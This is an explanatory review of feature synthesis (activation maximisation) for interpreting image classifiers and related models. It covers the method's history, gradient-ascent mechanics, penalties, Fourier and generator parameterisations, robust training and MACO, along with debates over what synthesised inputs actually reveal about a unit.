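# Feature synthesis: inputs built to activate neurons, and whether they show what a unit computes

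## What is a synthesised input, and what would it mean for it to reveal what a unit computes?

Feature synthesis is a family of methods for studying neural networks, the layered mathematical functions behind image recognition and language models. A researcher picks one part of a trained network and builds an input from scratch that makes that part respond as strongly as possible. For an image network, the input is a picture, often an odd one, such as a field of overlapping feathers or a crowd of red discs with black spots. The search for such an input is called activation maximisation or, for image networks, usually feature visualisation.

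Researchers hope the synthesised picture shows what the chosen part of the network does. Nobody writes a network's inner parts by hand. Training adjusts thousands or billions of numbers until the outputs are right, but doesn't record what any of them is for. People disagree about whether a synthesised picture can show what a part does, partly because they mean different things by "what it does". Most of the experiments date from 2009 to 2024 and concern image classifiers, which are networks that assign a picture to one of a fixed set of classes.

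### A small classifier and its units

*CNN Explainer* (Wang, Turko and colleagues, 2020) presents a teaching tool built around a classifier small enough to understand as a whole. The classifier sorts colour images of 64 by 64 pixels into ten classes, including ladybug, pizza and espresso, with about 71% accuracy. Each pixel has three colour values, so an image is a list of 12,288 numbers, and everything the network does is arithmetic on that list.

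The early layers slide small grids of weights, called kernels, across the image. At each position the network multiplies the weights by the values underneath, sums the products and adds a constant, the bias. The sum is large where the patch of image resembles the kernel, such as where a dark edge runs in the right direction. A step called ReLU then replaces every negative result with zero. The results for one kernel across all positions form a grid called a channel. Later layers repeat the procedure on the channels below them, so they can respond to combinations of edges, then to textures and parts of objects. The last layer produces ten raw scores, one per class, called class outputs or logits. A final step, softmax, rescales them so that they add up to one.

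A unit is whichever part of the network a researcher chooses to study. It may be a single neuron (one position in one channel), a whole channel, the output for a class such as ladybug, or a direction, meaning a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer. Its activation is the number it outputs for a given input. A channel outputs a grid of numbers, which researchers commonly average to get one number.

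For a photograph of a ladybug, the gradient of the ladybug score with respect to the image lists how much the score would change if each of the 12,288 values rose slightly. A single backward pass through the network computes it. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, explain the gradient through a simplified case in which the score is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a bias, S(I) = w·I + b, where I is the image, w the weights and b the bias. The gradient would then be w for every image, and the size of each weight would measure the importance of its pixel. A real network's score is not linear, so the gradient holds only near the image at which it is computed.

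Simonyan and colleagues use this gradient in two ways. They map where the score is most sensitive by displaying the gradient's size at each pixel of a fixed photograph. They synthesise an input by repeatedly changing the picture a little in the direction of the gradient, recomputing the gradient after each change. The weights stay frozen throughout.

A synthesised input can fully reveal what a first-layer unit computes. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, point out that such a unit, before any ReLU or similar step, is a weighted sum of its inputs. Among all inputs x of the same overall size (the same norm), the one that maximises w·x is proportional to the weights w. The synthesised input therefore shows the unit's weights up to scale, and anyone who also knew the scale and the bias could calculate the unit's response to any other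 input. In higher layers, the non-linear steps between layers remove this guarantee, and most of the argument about feature synthesis is over how much a synthesised input still reveals there.

### From a cat's visual cortex to DeepDream

*Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) traces the idea to neuroscience in the 1950s, when David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed images to a cat while recording from its visual cortex. One cell fired strongly for a bar of light at a certain position and angle. Neuroscientists call such an image the cell's preferred stimulus. Hubel and Wiesel could only find one among the images they tried, whereas someone with a network's weights can compute how to change an image to increase a unit's activation.

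Erhan and colleagues did this in June 2009, with the stated aim of "visualizing what a unit computes in an arbitrary layer". Their networks were small and trained on handwritten digits and 12-by-12-pixel patches of natural images. They ran the search from nine random starting points per unit and were surprised that most runs ended at roughly the same pattern. When they fed the patterns back in, each mostly activated the unit it came from and not its neighbours. With 20-by-20-pixel patches, the runs no longer ended at similar patterns, and they wondered whether it was realistic to expect a simple picture of a higher-layer unit for larger images.

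Simonyan and colleagues soon produced larger, recognisable class images from a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes on which most later work relies. In *Inceptionism*, published in June 2015, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) at Google turned random noise into images of bananas. Their images for "dumbbell" included a muscular arm, and they suggested that the training photographs might never have shown a dumbbell without one. They also started from an ordinary photograph and amplified whatever a whole layer responded to, which filled clouds with birds and dogs. Two weeks later they released the code in a post titled *DeepDream*, and most people know the technique as a source of psychedelic art.

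In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) made legible pictures for every channel of GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier also called InceptionV1. They thought the method was one of the most promising in the field, but warned that by itself it would never give a completely satisfactory understanding. Google conceded in its announcement of *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) that the 2017 work had left out how the neurons connect to what the network does in practice. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability (the attempt to explain networks by their internal workings), nonetheless counts these studies among the field's foundations.

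### Three ways to study a unit

Suppose you want to know what one channel halfway up the ladybug classifier does. The obvious approach is to run a large collection of images through the network and keep those that activate the channel most. These real pictures are called the channel's dataset examples. As Olah and colleagues note, you can also look at images in the collection that activate the channel moderately or barely, and so see the whole range of its behaviour.

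The images that most activate a unit may not show which of their features it responds to. Nguyen and colleagues observe that if the top image shows a bird on a branch, it is unclear whether the bird or the branch is responsible. The customary nine top images may all illustrate just one of several things the unit responds to, and the image that would settle the question may not be in the collection. The choice of collection can also change the interpretation. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review of the field, cites a 2021 experiment on the language model BERT in which human annotators gave the same directions dramatically different meanings depending on which dataset supplied the examples.

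Feature attribution starts from one input and scores its parts by how much they contributed to the network's output. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, for example, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) covered parts of an image and watched the classifier's output. A part mattered if covering it lowered the score. The gradient map described above gives similar information in one pass. People call any such result a saliency map. Making one requires a particular input and usually access to gradients. Barez and colleagues note that a saliency map shows which parts of the input matter but not how the network uses them, that attribution methods can disagree substantially about the same prediction, and that some have turned out to be insensitive to the network's own parameters. A map for one ladybug photograph also doesn't show which parts would matter in another.

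Synthesis needs the network's weights, or at least its gradients, but in its basic form it needs no images. The main argument for it, from Olah and colleagues, is that it separates what causes a response from what merely accompanies the cause. If every ladybug in a dataset sits on a green leaf, dataset examples can't show whether a channel responds to the ladybug or the leaf. Synthesis isn't limited to the images in the dataset, so a leaf should appear only if leaves raise the activation.

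An unconstrained search tends to produce noise that activates the unit, so researchers add a prior, a constraint or learned model that steers the search towards smooth or natural-looking pictures. It then becomes hard to tell which features of the picture come from the network and which from the prior. Nguyen and colleagues raised this problem in 2019, and *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) still lists bias from hand-made constraints as a weakness of the approach. The search also normally returns a single extreme, which reveals little about milder responses. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) takes the method back to neuroscience by applying it to a model of the brain's responses, and gets face-like images for a region known to respond to faces. But it warns that the optimised images exceed anything in the natural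 range, which makes it risky to infer from them what a region "really encodes".

### Faults that no available dataset shows

The case for synthesis looks strongest when nobody has an example of the input that matters. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) make this case using trojans in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*. A trojan is a fault that somebody deliberately plants in a network, usually by tampering with some of the training data, so that a particular input feature, the trigger, causes a wrong output. In one example, a smiley-face patch pasted anywhere in a photograph made a ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet classifier, label the photograph a bullfrog about 96% of the time.

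Somebody with only ordinary test photographs would have little chance of noticing the smiley's effect. The top dataset examples for the bullfrog output would be frogs, and an attribution map can highlight a smiley only in an image that contains one. Synthesis starts from the bullfrog output and searches for images that raise it. If a smiley raises it, the search may produce a smiley, but it may also produce a frog, since frogs raise the score too. This is a reason to try synthesis, but it doesn't guarantee that the method works.

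The same reasoning applies to faults that nobody planted. Nguyen and colleagues synthesised images to make a captioning network output "A bird is sitting on a branch", and got branches with no birds. This suggested that a branch alone could produce a caption about a bird. The researchers then erased the bird from a real photograph of a bird on a branch, and the caption still mentioned a bird, confirming this.

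Synthesis is also used to build inputs that make a model fail, which is different from describing a unit, though the two often go under one name. Casper and colleagues test methods that visualise neurons alongside methods that build patches meant to make a classifier fail. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, use activation maximisation for both purposes. On three convolutional classifiers and a vision transformer (a newer design that processes an image as a sequence of patches), they obtained red-and-black spotted patterns for the ladybug output and also built adversarial examples, which are inputs that cause misclassification.

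The two uses need different evidence. To show that an input makes a network fail, you run the network on it and look at the output. The input can be ugly or untypical, so meaningless noise that the network labels "bell pepper" still counts as a failure. The same noise is almost useless to a person as a description of the bell pepper unit. A description has to hold for all the inputs nobody has tried yet, which no single run can confirm.

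### Three things "reveals" could mean

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* treats any explanation of a network component as a hypothesis until someone has validated it. The claim that a synthesised picture "reveals what the unit computes" combines at least three hypotheses, and each needs its own test.

In one sense, a synthesised input reveals what a unit computes if it lets a person predict the unit's response to ordinary inputs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, treat this as the minimum that "understanding" a unit could mean. Someone who has seen the synthesised picture should be able to say something about the unit's activation on a new image. Borowski and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested this by measuring how well participants predicted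 activations, where chance was 50%.

Another test is whether the network processes the synthesised picture as it processes ordinary inputs. If a synthesised ladybug raises the ladybug score, it should do so through the same intermediate units that real ladybugs activate. Researchers can check this by comparing activations layer by layer, without a human judge.

The remaining hypothesis is that the picture matches the mechanism in the weights. Researchers can sometimes work out from the connections what a unit combines, such as four curve channels arranged in a ring, and then check whether the picture shows a ring. Erhan and colleagues made a rough comparison of this kind in 2009. They compared their pictures with ones assembled from the strongest connections to the layer below, found both similarities and differences, and noted that they had no objective measure for the comparison.

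A synthesised input can help people predict which images activate a unit without accurately showing how the unit computes its response, and the reverse can also happen. A picture of red discs with black spots might let people pick out the ladybug photographs almost every time, even if it activated the unit through some fine texture that no photograph contains. Or the picture might match the strongest connections in the weights exactly and still mislead people, because the unit also responds to several things the picture leaves out. Geirhos and colleagues built an extreme case by wiring a unit into InceptionV1 that responds to feathers in natural images, but for which the standard visualisation method produces a donut. The donut accurately reflects part of the wiring, a path from a donut unit, but that path is inactive whenever the network processes a photograph.

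## How is an input built by climbing a unit's gradient?

The weights of a first-layer unit already show which input maximises it. A unit deeper in the network has no such shortcut, so researchers search for the input. They want the x* that solves

x* = argmax [ f(x) − λR(x) ]

where f(x) is the unit's activation for input x, and "argmax" means the x that makes the bracket as large as possible. R(x) is a penalty, a number that grows as the picture takes on some unwanted property, such as extreme brightness or speckle. The factor λ sets how much the penalty counts. If λ is zero, only the activation matters.

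The search starts from some picture x₀ and repeats one update:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + η [ ∇f(xₜ) − λ∇R(xₜ) ]

Here ∇ is the gradient with respect to the pixel values, and η is the step size. This procedure is called gradient ascent because each step moves in the direction that increases the bracketed expression fastest.

### One turn of the loop

Most searches start from random noise. Simonyan and colleagues started from an image of zeros, because their network took pictures with the average training image subtracted, and they added the average back at the end. The computer runs the starting picture forward through the network and records the unit's activation. It then computes the gradient with a backward pass, the same calculation that training uses to adjust the weights. The computer adds a small multiple of the gradient to the picture and repeats the process for a hundred to a few thousand steps.

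The steps have to be small because the gradient is accurate only near the current picture. Even a long search may find only a local maximum, a picture that no small change would improve. A very different picture might activate the unit more. One remedy is to search several times. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent ran five searches of 3,000 steps for each brain region and used the picture with the highest predicted activation as their main result.

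A unit that computes 3a + b from two pixel values, a and b, is small enough to work through by hand. Its gradient is (3, 1) everywhere, since raising a by one adds 3 to the activation and raising b by one adds 1. Without a penalty the search never ends, because both pixels can always get brighter. Subtracting the size penalty (a² + b²)/2, with λ = 1, changes the gradient to (3 − a, 1 − b), which is zero at (3, 1). From (0, 0), with a step size of one half, the search goes to (1.5, 0.5), then (2.25, 0.75), then about (2.63, 0.88), and approaches (3, 1). The final pixel values have the same 3-to-1 ratio as the unit's weights, and their brightness depends on the strength of the penalty.

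### Choosing what to maximise

If f is the activation of a single neuron, the search changes only the pixels that feed into that neuron. The picture doesn't show how much each of those pixels matters. If f is the average over a whole channel, the picture fills with copies of the same pattern, because the channel has a neuron centred near every pixel. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* (2018) describes a way to see which areas matter. Each pixel gets an opacity as well as a colour, the computer lays the picture over a different random background at every step, and the objective rewards transparency. Areas that hardly affect the activation then tend to turn transparent.

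The target can also be a direction in a layer's activations. *Probing the Probes* (2025) uses directions that represent concepts such as "boat" or "horse", and maximises the cosine similarity between the layer's activations and the direction, which measures how closely the two align regardless of their magnitudes. Another possible target is a feature from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses a layer's activations as a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. *SALVE* (2025) synthesises images for such features in image classifiers, and *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) does so for diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step.

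To build an input for a class, researchers can maximise either the class's raw score or the probability that softmax computes from all the scores. If a classifier has two classes, and the ladybug score is 2 while the other is 0, softmax gives ladybug a probability of about 88%. Raising the ladybug score to 4 or lowering the other score to −2 increases this to 98%. Maximising the probability can therefore remove evidence for other classes without adding any for ladybug. Simonyan and colleagues used the raw score for this reason, and their results were less clear when they tried the probability. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah and colleagues also got better pictures from raw scores, but they suggested the reason might simply be that softmax makes the search harder.

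Maximising the raw score can produce an image that also activates other units. Nguyen and colleagues point out that an image synthesised for "hartebeest" will probably also activate "impala", since the two antelopes look alike, and the impala unit may even respond more strongly. Maximising the probability instead favours features that distinguish the hartebeest. Bladon and Bent had a similar problem with their brain model, where images made for one region tended to activate many others, so they subtracted the average predicted activation of the rest of the cortex from that of the target region. Objectives like these two look for what activates a unit more than it activates others, while the raw score is a measure only of how strongly the unit itself responds.

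### Why an unconstrained search finds noise

On a real classifier, an unconstrained search usually ends in fine, meaningless speckle, partly because images have so many pixels. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If the gradient for each value averages 0.001 in size, and the search moves each value by 0.01 in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by about 1.5. Hardly anybody would see a change of 0.01 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Drawing a recognisable object requires neighbouring pixels to change together, and the formula has no term that favours this.

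The network's design also contributes to the noise. Many convolutional layers move their kernel two pixels at a time. A kernel three pixels wide then covers every second pixel twice and the ones in between once, so the gradient alternates between strong and weak on the way back, which makes a checkerboard in two dimensions. Max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest value in each small block, send the gradient back only to that value. Olah and colleagues think these operations are an important part of the explanation, but say they don't fully understand why the noise forms.

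Adversarial examples come from nearly the same procedure. If the search starts from a photograph of a school bus and climbs the "ostrich" score, it soon produces an image that still looks like the bus but is labelled an ostrich by the network. Starting from random noise gives speckle that the network labels an ostrich with equal confidence. The unit does respond to the pattern in both cases, so the speckle is a valid result of the search. A researcher who adds a constraint chooses to leave out this part of the unit's behaviour, because photographs don't contain such patterns and people can't interpret them.

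### Penalties and blurring

The size penalty used by Simonyan and colleagues, λ times the sum of the squared pixel values, keeps pixels from becoming extreme but does little to reduce speckle. Researchers reduce speckle by penalising differences between neighbouring pixels.

Take the two-pixel unit again and add the smoothness penalty (a − b)²/2 to the size penalty. At the new optimum, the gradient of the whole expression is zero for both pixels:

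3 − a − (a − b) = 0  and  1 − b + (a − b) = 0

The solution is a = 7/3 and b = 5/3, or about (2.33, 1.67). The unit still computes 3a + b, but someone who read the weights off this picture would conclude that the first pixel counts 1.4 times as much as the second, when it counts three times as much. A unit that computes (7/3)a + (5/3)b would give the same picture with the size penalty alone. As the smoothness penalty gets stronger, the optimum approaches (2, 2), a uniform grey.

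Part of every synthesised picture therefore comes from the constraint. In the two-pixel case, anyone who knows the penalties can recover the unit's weights from the picture, because at an optimum the unit's gradient must equal the gradient of the penalties. At (7/3, 5/3) that gradient is (3, 1), which matches the true weights. One picture is enough here because a linear unit has the same gradient everywhere. The same equation holds at the optimum for a deep unit, but it gives the unit's gradient only at that picture, and the unit may behave quite differently a short distance away.

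The usual smoothness penalty is total variation, which adds up the sizes of the differences between neighbouring pixels without squaring them. If brightness rises by 10 units at a single sharp edge, the penalty is 10 under total variation and 100 if the differences are squared. If the same rise is spread over ten steps of one unit, the penalty is 10 either way. A squared penalty therefore turns sharp edges into ramps, while total variation favours neither.

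*Understanding Regularization to Visualize Convolutional Neural Networks* (Baust, Ludwig and colleagues, 2018) shows that blurring the picture slightly after every step is a form of squared penalty. This blurring is easy to program, but it softens real edges along with the noise. The researcher can instead blur the gradient before adding it to the picture. Each step's contribution is then blurred only once, rather than again at every later step.

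Baust and colleagues compared blurring the gradient with blurring the picture for the "king crab" output of VGG19, an ImageNet classifier. Blurring only the gradient produced fine detail but no large shapes. Blurring the picture produced both, along with people in the background holding the crab, as in some ImageNet photographs. A researcher checking whether the classifier associates king crabs with people could therefore miss the evidence by blurring only the gradient.

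The strength of a constraint is usually a matter of judgement too. Bladon and Bent chose the smallest value at which they could see the fine texture recede without any effect on larger shapes. This is a sensible way to get a legible picture, but it means that the picture depends partly on someone's idea of how it should look.

Pictures made with identical settings are easier to interpret. Bladon and Bent used the same settings for all seven brain regions, so the settings alone can't explain why one region gave face-like features and another gave straight lines. Zhu and Cangelosi applied the same procedure to four classifiers and got repeated clusters of ladybugs from MobileNet, a small convolutional network, but diffuse patterns from a vision transformer. This difference must come partly from the networks, although another procedure might have produced a different one.

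### Random shifts and rotations

Researchers can reduce noise by randomly shifting, rotating and rescaling the picture slightly before each step, instead of penalising noise directly. The search then favours pictures that keep activation high on average across these changes. The effect of speckle usually depends on exactly how it lines up with the network's grid. After a shift of one pixel, the gradient points towards a different speckle pattern, so over many steps these updates largely cancel out. A curve or a patch of fur still activates the unit after a small shift, so its contributions add up.

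Olah and colleagues found that even small movements were very effective. At each step they shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and then shifted it again by up to 8 pixels. But if a unit does depend on exact position or angle, the movements hide that dependence too. For example, if the search rotated the image through every angle, the result would not reveal that a unit responds only to upright faces.

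Smoothing and random movement do little to improve the layout of the whole picture. Nguyen and colleagues describe images for "bell pepper" that contain several scattered pieces of pepper. The network may have learned only local signs of a pepper, such as shiny green skin. Or the search may be responsible, since changing pixels individually can raise the score more easily by adding another shiny patch than by completing one pepper. We can't tell these explanations apart by looking only at the images.

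### Describing the picture in other terms

The search so far adjusts pixels, but it can adjust any set of numbers that a computer can turn into an image, as long as the gradient can pass back through that step. Such a set of numbers is called a parameterisation of the image, and the choice of parameterisation affects the result even when the objective stays the same.

The most common alternative is the Fourier parameterisation, which builds the image as a sum of waves. Low-frequency waves make broad areas of light and dark, and high-frequency waves make fine detail. In photographs, most of the energy is in the low frequencies. *Feature Visualization* (2017) scales the waves to match, so that a step of a given size changes broad shapes much more than fine texture. Red, green and blue values also tend to rise and fall together in photographs, so Olah and colleagues measured these correlations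 in the training images and let the search adjust uncorrelated mixtures of the three colours.

To apply this kind of scaling to the two-pixel unit with only its size penalty, we can describe the picture by the average of its two pixels and the difference between them, and scale the difference down by half. The gradient passes through this scaling on the way back, and the resulting step passes through it again on the way to the picture, so the difference grows at a quarter of its former rate. The first step from (0, 0) reaches (1.125, 0.875) instead of (1.5, 0.5). After ten steps the picture is at about (2.7, 1.3). A long enough search still arrives at (3, 1), because the scaling changes the route but not the optimum.

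A deep unit's activation has many local maxima, so searches that take different routes can end at different pictures. Searches also stop before they fully settle. Olah and colleagues found that their pictures kept improving as they increased the number of steps exponentially, and they couldn't tell whether the Fourier version only speeds up the search or also leads it to other maxima. Either effect makes the finished picture smoother than a search on pixels would, so the distinction hardly matters to somebody looking at it.

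Fort and Whitaker (2025) get a similar effect in *Direct Ascent Synthesis* by building the image as a sum of grids of different sizes, from a single cell to the full 224 by 224 pixels. Each cell of a 4-by-4 grid covers 3,136 pixels and sums their gradients. Speckle that changes sign from pixel to pixel cancels out, while a consistent push towards dark or light accumulates.

The method was applied to CLIP, a family of models that turn both images and captions into lists of numbers, so that a picture can be scored by how well it matches a caption. Adjusting pixels directly produced noise. Randomly shifting the image, adding noise and using three models at once gave the results some structure, and adding the stack of grids produced coherent scenes, such as an erupting volcano.

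Fort and Whitaker conclude that models trained only to recognise images contain a great deal of knowledge about how to generate them. The volcano must come largely from CLIP, since the grids contain no information about volcanoes. The natural look is harder to attribute to the model. Fort and Whitaker point out that strength falls with frequency in their images as it does in photographs, but the grids favour low frequencies from the start. For some pictures, they also added phrases about rendering and lighting to the caption, and discouraged written text because the caption's words would otherwise appear in the image.

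A compositional pattern-producing network, or CPPN, restricts the picture more severely. It is a small network that takes the position of a pixel and returns its colour. The search adjusts the network's weights rather than the pixels themselves. Because nearby positions tend to get similar colours, the pictures consist of smooth, glowing shapes. Large forms appear early in the search and finer ones later.

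A CPPN of a given size cannot represent every picture, whereas a scaled Fourier sum can, though the search might be slow to reach some of them. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* reports that the number of layers and other details of the CPPN strongly affect the result, with deeper CPPNs producing finer detail. Two researchers could therefore study the same unit with different CPPNs and get visibly different pictures.

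Most of this toolkit dates from 2015 to 2018, and researchers still use it. *Probing the Probes* uses the 2017 method with a public software library's default settings. *SALVE* combines a size penalty, total variation and random transformations. *Towards Distributed Neural Architectures* (2025) uses Fourier coefficients and corrected colours, and adds pixel noise that fades to zero over 2,048 steps. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* applies total variation to a diffusion model's compressed representation.

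Newer work has also measured the effects of some of these choices. For the face region in their brain model, Bladon and Bent found that fixing the large shapes at low resolution before allowing fine detail raised a measure of the image's selectivity from 3.59 to 13.33. Allowing colour, which tripled the number of values to adjust, barely changed the predicted activation (from 0.339 to 0.343) but covered the face with fine adversarial texture.

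### Prototype Generation

If constraints affect the picture, one response is to use as few as possible. *Prototype Generation* (Tagade and Rumbelow, 2023) does this for class outputs. Tagade and Rumbelow explain in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) that stronger constraints might make pictures easier to recognise, but might also add plausible details unrelated to what the network learned.

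The method adjusts pixels directly because Tagade and Rumbelow found that adjusting Fourier coefficients produced images unrepresentative of the class. It first changes a random image until the classifier assigns every class about the same probability, so that the starting point doesn't favour any class. It then raises the chosen class's score over 512 steps, lightly penalising differences between neighbouring pixels and randomly shifting, rotating and rescaling the image at each step.

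To choose the range of these movements, they tried 125 combinations on the "goldfish" output of ResNet-18, a small ImageNet classifier. They kept the combination with the highest path similarity, their measure of how closely a picture's internal activations resemble those of real goldfish photographs. The best combination scored 0.564 and the fifth best 0.560, so the choice among the top five hardly mattered.

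| Work | What the search adjusts | Random changes at each step | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Feature Visualization* | Scaled Fourier coefficients, uncorrelated colours | Shifts of up to 16 and then 8 pixels, scaling within 5%, rotation within 5 degrees | 2,560 |
| Tagade and Rumbelow | Pixels | Shifts of up to half the image, scaling within 30%, rotation of up to 180 degrees | 512 |
| Zhu and Cangelosi | Fourier coefficients | Shifts, scaling and rotation | 1,000 |
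| Fort and Whitaker | A sum of grids from 1 × 1 to 224 × 224 | Shifts of up to 56 pixels, pixel noise | 100 |

Only some of these constraints are weak. Prototype Generation assumes little about frequencies or colours, but its random movements are far larger than those in the 2017 recipe. A picture that has to activate a class output at every angle can't show that the output responds more strongly to one orientation. Tagade and Rumbelow also chose the settings for path similarity, then used path similarity as their main evidence that the pictures are faithful. That evidence comes from classes other than goldfish, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

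For the later competition on finding planted trojans, they also changed the objective from the class score to a cosine similarity, because maximising the class score tended to bring out the strongest natural features of the class and hide subtler ones, such as a trigger.

### Networks trained to resist adversarial examples

Another way to get legible pictures with few constraints is to change the network. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, trained versions of ResNet-50 to resist adversarial examples. Ordinary training adjusts the weights θ to reduce the average error on the training images. Robust training reduces the error on the worst small change δ to each image:

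minimise over θ the average of [ max L(x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

Here L is the error, y is the correct label and ‖δ‖ is the overall size of the change. For each training image, the computer takes seven gradient steps to find a change that makes the error as large as possible within the limit ε, then adjusts the weights to classify the altered image correctly. The limit ε was 3. A change of that size, spread evenly over 150,528 values between 0 and 1, alters each value by less than 0.01.

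Engstrom and colleagues then maximised single units in the layer just before the class outputs, without any penalty, blurring or random movement. The standard ResNet-50 produced patterns that looked meaningless and often resembled the starting image. The robust one produced recognisable features, including two they labelled "insect legs" and "long fish". The same feature appeared whether the search began from noise or from a photograph, and also in the test photographs that activated the unit most.

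Another of their experiments suggests why. They tried to alter one photograph so that it produced the same internal activations as an unrelated one, while limiting how much the pixels could change. With the standard network they came close after changes too small to notice. With the robust network they couldn't get close until the changes were much larger than those used in its training. Tiny adjustments scattered over thousands of pixels have little effect on the robust network, so a search has to make visible changes.

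Robust training lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet test images from 76.1% for the standard network to 57.9%, but raised accuracy under attack from 0.1% to 35.2%.

Engstrom and colleagues argue that their pictures are based fully on the model, because they added no constraint during the search. But they also describe robust training itself as a prior. They chose to train the network to ignore small changes because people ignore them too. This puts the constraint in the weights rather than the search, so a picture can be faithful to those weights without being faithful to any other network's. A hospital that wants to inspect a standard classifier it already uses learns little from the pictures of a robust substitute, because the two networks differ in their sensitivity to small changes, which produced the noise in the standard network's pictures.

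## How are real images used to make the results look natural?

Penalties, blurring and random shifts capture only rough facts about photographs, such as that neighbouring pixels tend to match. Collections of real images contain far more information, and researchers have used it to guide the search. Some methods use only an average of many photographs, while others use a complete image generator. Using more of this information tends to make the result easier to recognise, but makes it harder to tell which parts of the picture the unit responds to.

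### Searching a generator's code

Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, put a second network, an image generator G, in front of the one they study. The generator turns a list of numbers, called a code, into a picture. The search adjusts the code y instead of the pixels:

y* = argmax [ f(G(y)) − λ‖y‖ ]

As before, f is the unit's activation. The gradient passes back from the unit to the picture, then through the generator to the code, while the weights of both networks stay fixed. The penalty on the size of the code is small (λ = 0.005).

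The generator was trained to reverse part of CaffeNet, an eight-layer ImageNet classifier, by reconstructing photographs from the activations they produce in CaffeNet's sixth layer. The training objective favored reconstructions that matched the original pixels, produced similar activations to the original in a comparison network, and were classified as real by a third network trained to distinguish reconstructions from photographs. Because the code represents a layer's activations, Nguyen and colleagues could measure which values real photographs produce and keep the search within a similar range.

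Codes from convolutional layers produced repeated fragments of objects, while codes from the later, fully connected layers produced coherent scenes. This is probably because each number in a fully connected layer's code affects the whole picture, so the search doesn't have to coordinate many small patches.

The method needs ImageNet photographs to train the generator, but no further images for each unit. The same generator worked well for a network that recognises 205 types of places and has almost the same design as CaffeNet. Its pictures were worse for GoogLeNet and a 50-layer ResNet, which differ more from CaffeNet. Nguyen and colleagues chose the search settings that gave the best-looking pictures. They found no correlation between how recognisable a picture was and how strongly it activated its unit.

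Some of the results led to discoveries that could be checked. For example, the frames synthesised for a network that classifies human activities in video didn't follow smoothly from one another. This suggested that the network ignores the order of frames, and shuffling the frames of a real video indeed made little difference to its classification.

### What the unit uses and what the generator adds

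The main objection to a strong prior is that it can produce a convincing picture of a whole object when the unit responds to only one part of it. For example, a generator trained on photographs of lawn mowers may add grass to a picture synthesised for "lawn mower" whether or not the unit responds to grass. This weakens Nguyen and colleagues' argument that grass in such a picture should make us more confident that the unit responds to it.

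The problem appears even with two pixels, a and b. Suppose they are equally bright in every photograph, and a generator has learned this, so it turns a code c into the picture (c, c). Units that compute 3a, 3b and 1.5a + 1.5b then all have an activation of 3c, so the search follows the same gradient for all three and ends at the same picture. A search that could adjust each pixel separately would distinguish them at the first step.

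Nguyen and colleagues tested whether their pictures reflect the unit or the prior. They trained three new networks, each on 1,000 ordinary ImageNet classes and 1,000 altered copies of those classes. They cut the copied photographs into quarters and rearranged them for the first network, swapped the colour channels for the second, and blurred the photographs for the third. The generator had never trained on such pictures, yet it produced cut-up objects, wrong colours and washed-out details for the units for the altered classes.

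So the generator can draw unnatural pictures when a unit responds much more strongly to them. But some natural-looking parts of an ordinary picture may not affect the unit. These networks were trained to distinguish each class from its altered copy, which rewarded sensitivity to layout, colour or sharpness. An ordinary classifier isn't trained on such copies, and if layout doesn't affect one of its units, the generator can supply a natural layout without lowering the activation.

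They also looked at classes for which the generator didn't produce whole objects, such as "school bus". Only about 2% of the training photographs for that class showed a complete bus in a standard view. When they moved these photographs into a separate class and trained a new network, the pictures for the new class showed entire buses with wheels and windows. The layout therefore depends on the network's training as well as the generator, but again this doesn't establish which parts of the bus the unit needs.

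### Borrowing only the spectrum

Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, consider it impossible to separate the contribution of a learned generator from that of the network under study. Their method, MACO, borrows a single statistic instead. It describes the picture as a sum of waves, as the Fourier parameterisation does. Each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which sets where its crests fall. MACO fixes every magnitude at its average over a set of photographs and searches only over the phases:

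φ* = argmax of the average over τ of f( τ( F⁻¹( r·e^{iφ} ) ) )

Here r is the list of fixed magnitudes, φ is the list of phases, and F⁻¹ adds the waves up into a picture. At each step, τ randomly crops the picture and adds noise. The method adjusts phases because people recognise objects mainly by phase. A sharp edge appears where the crests of many waves line up, and scattering the phases of those waves makes them look like clouds.

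The averages need computing only once, and the method has no penalty to tune. Fel and colleagues developed it because the 2017 recipe fails on newer networks. When they applied that recipe to a vision transformer, the pictures had much more energy in fine detail than photographs do. They hadn't seen this with older networks such as VGG.

They tested MACO on two vision transformers and a newer version of ResNet, using 500 class pictures for each. One test was whether six other classifiers recognised the intended class. For pictures made from FlexiViT, one of the transformers, the classifiers were right 64% to 96% of the time with MACO and 25% to 61% with the 2017 recipe.

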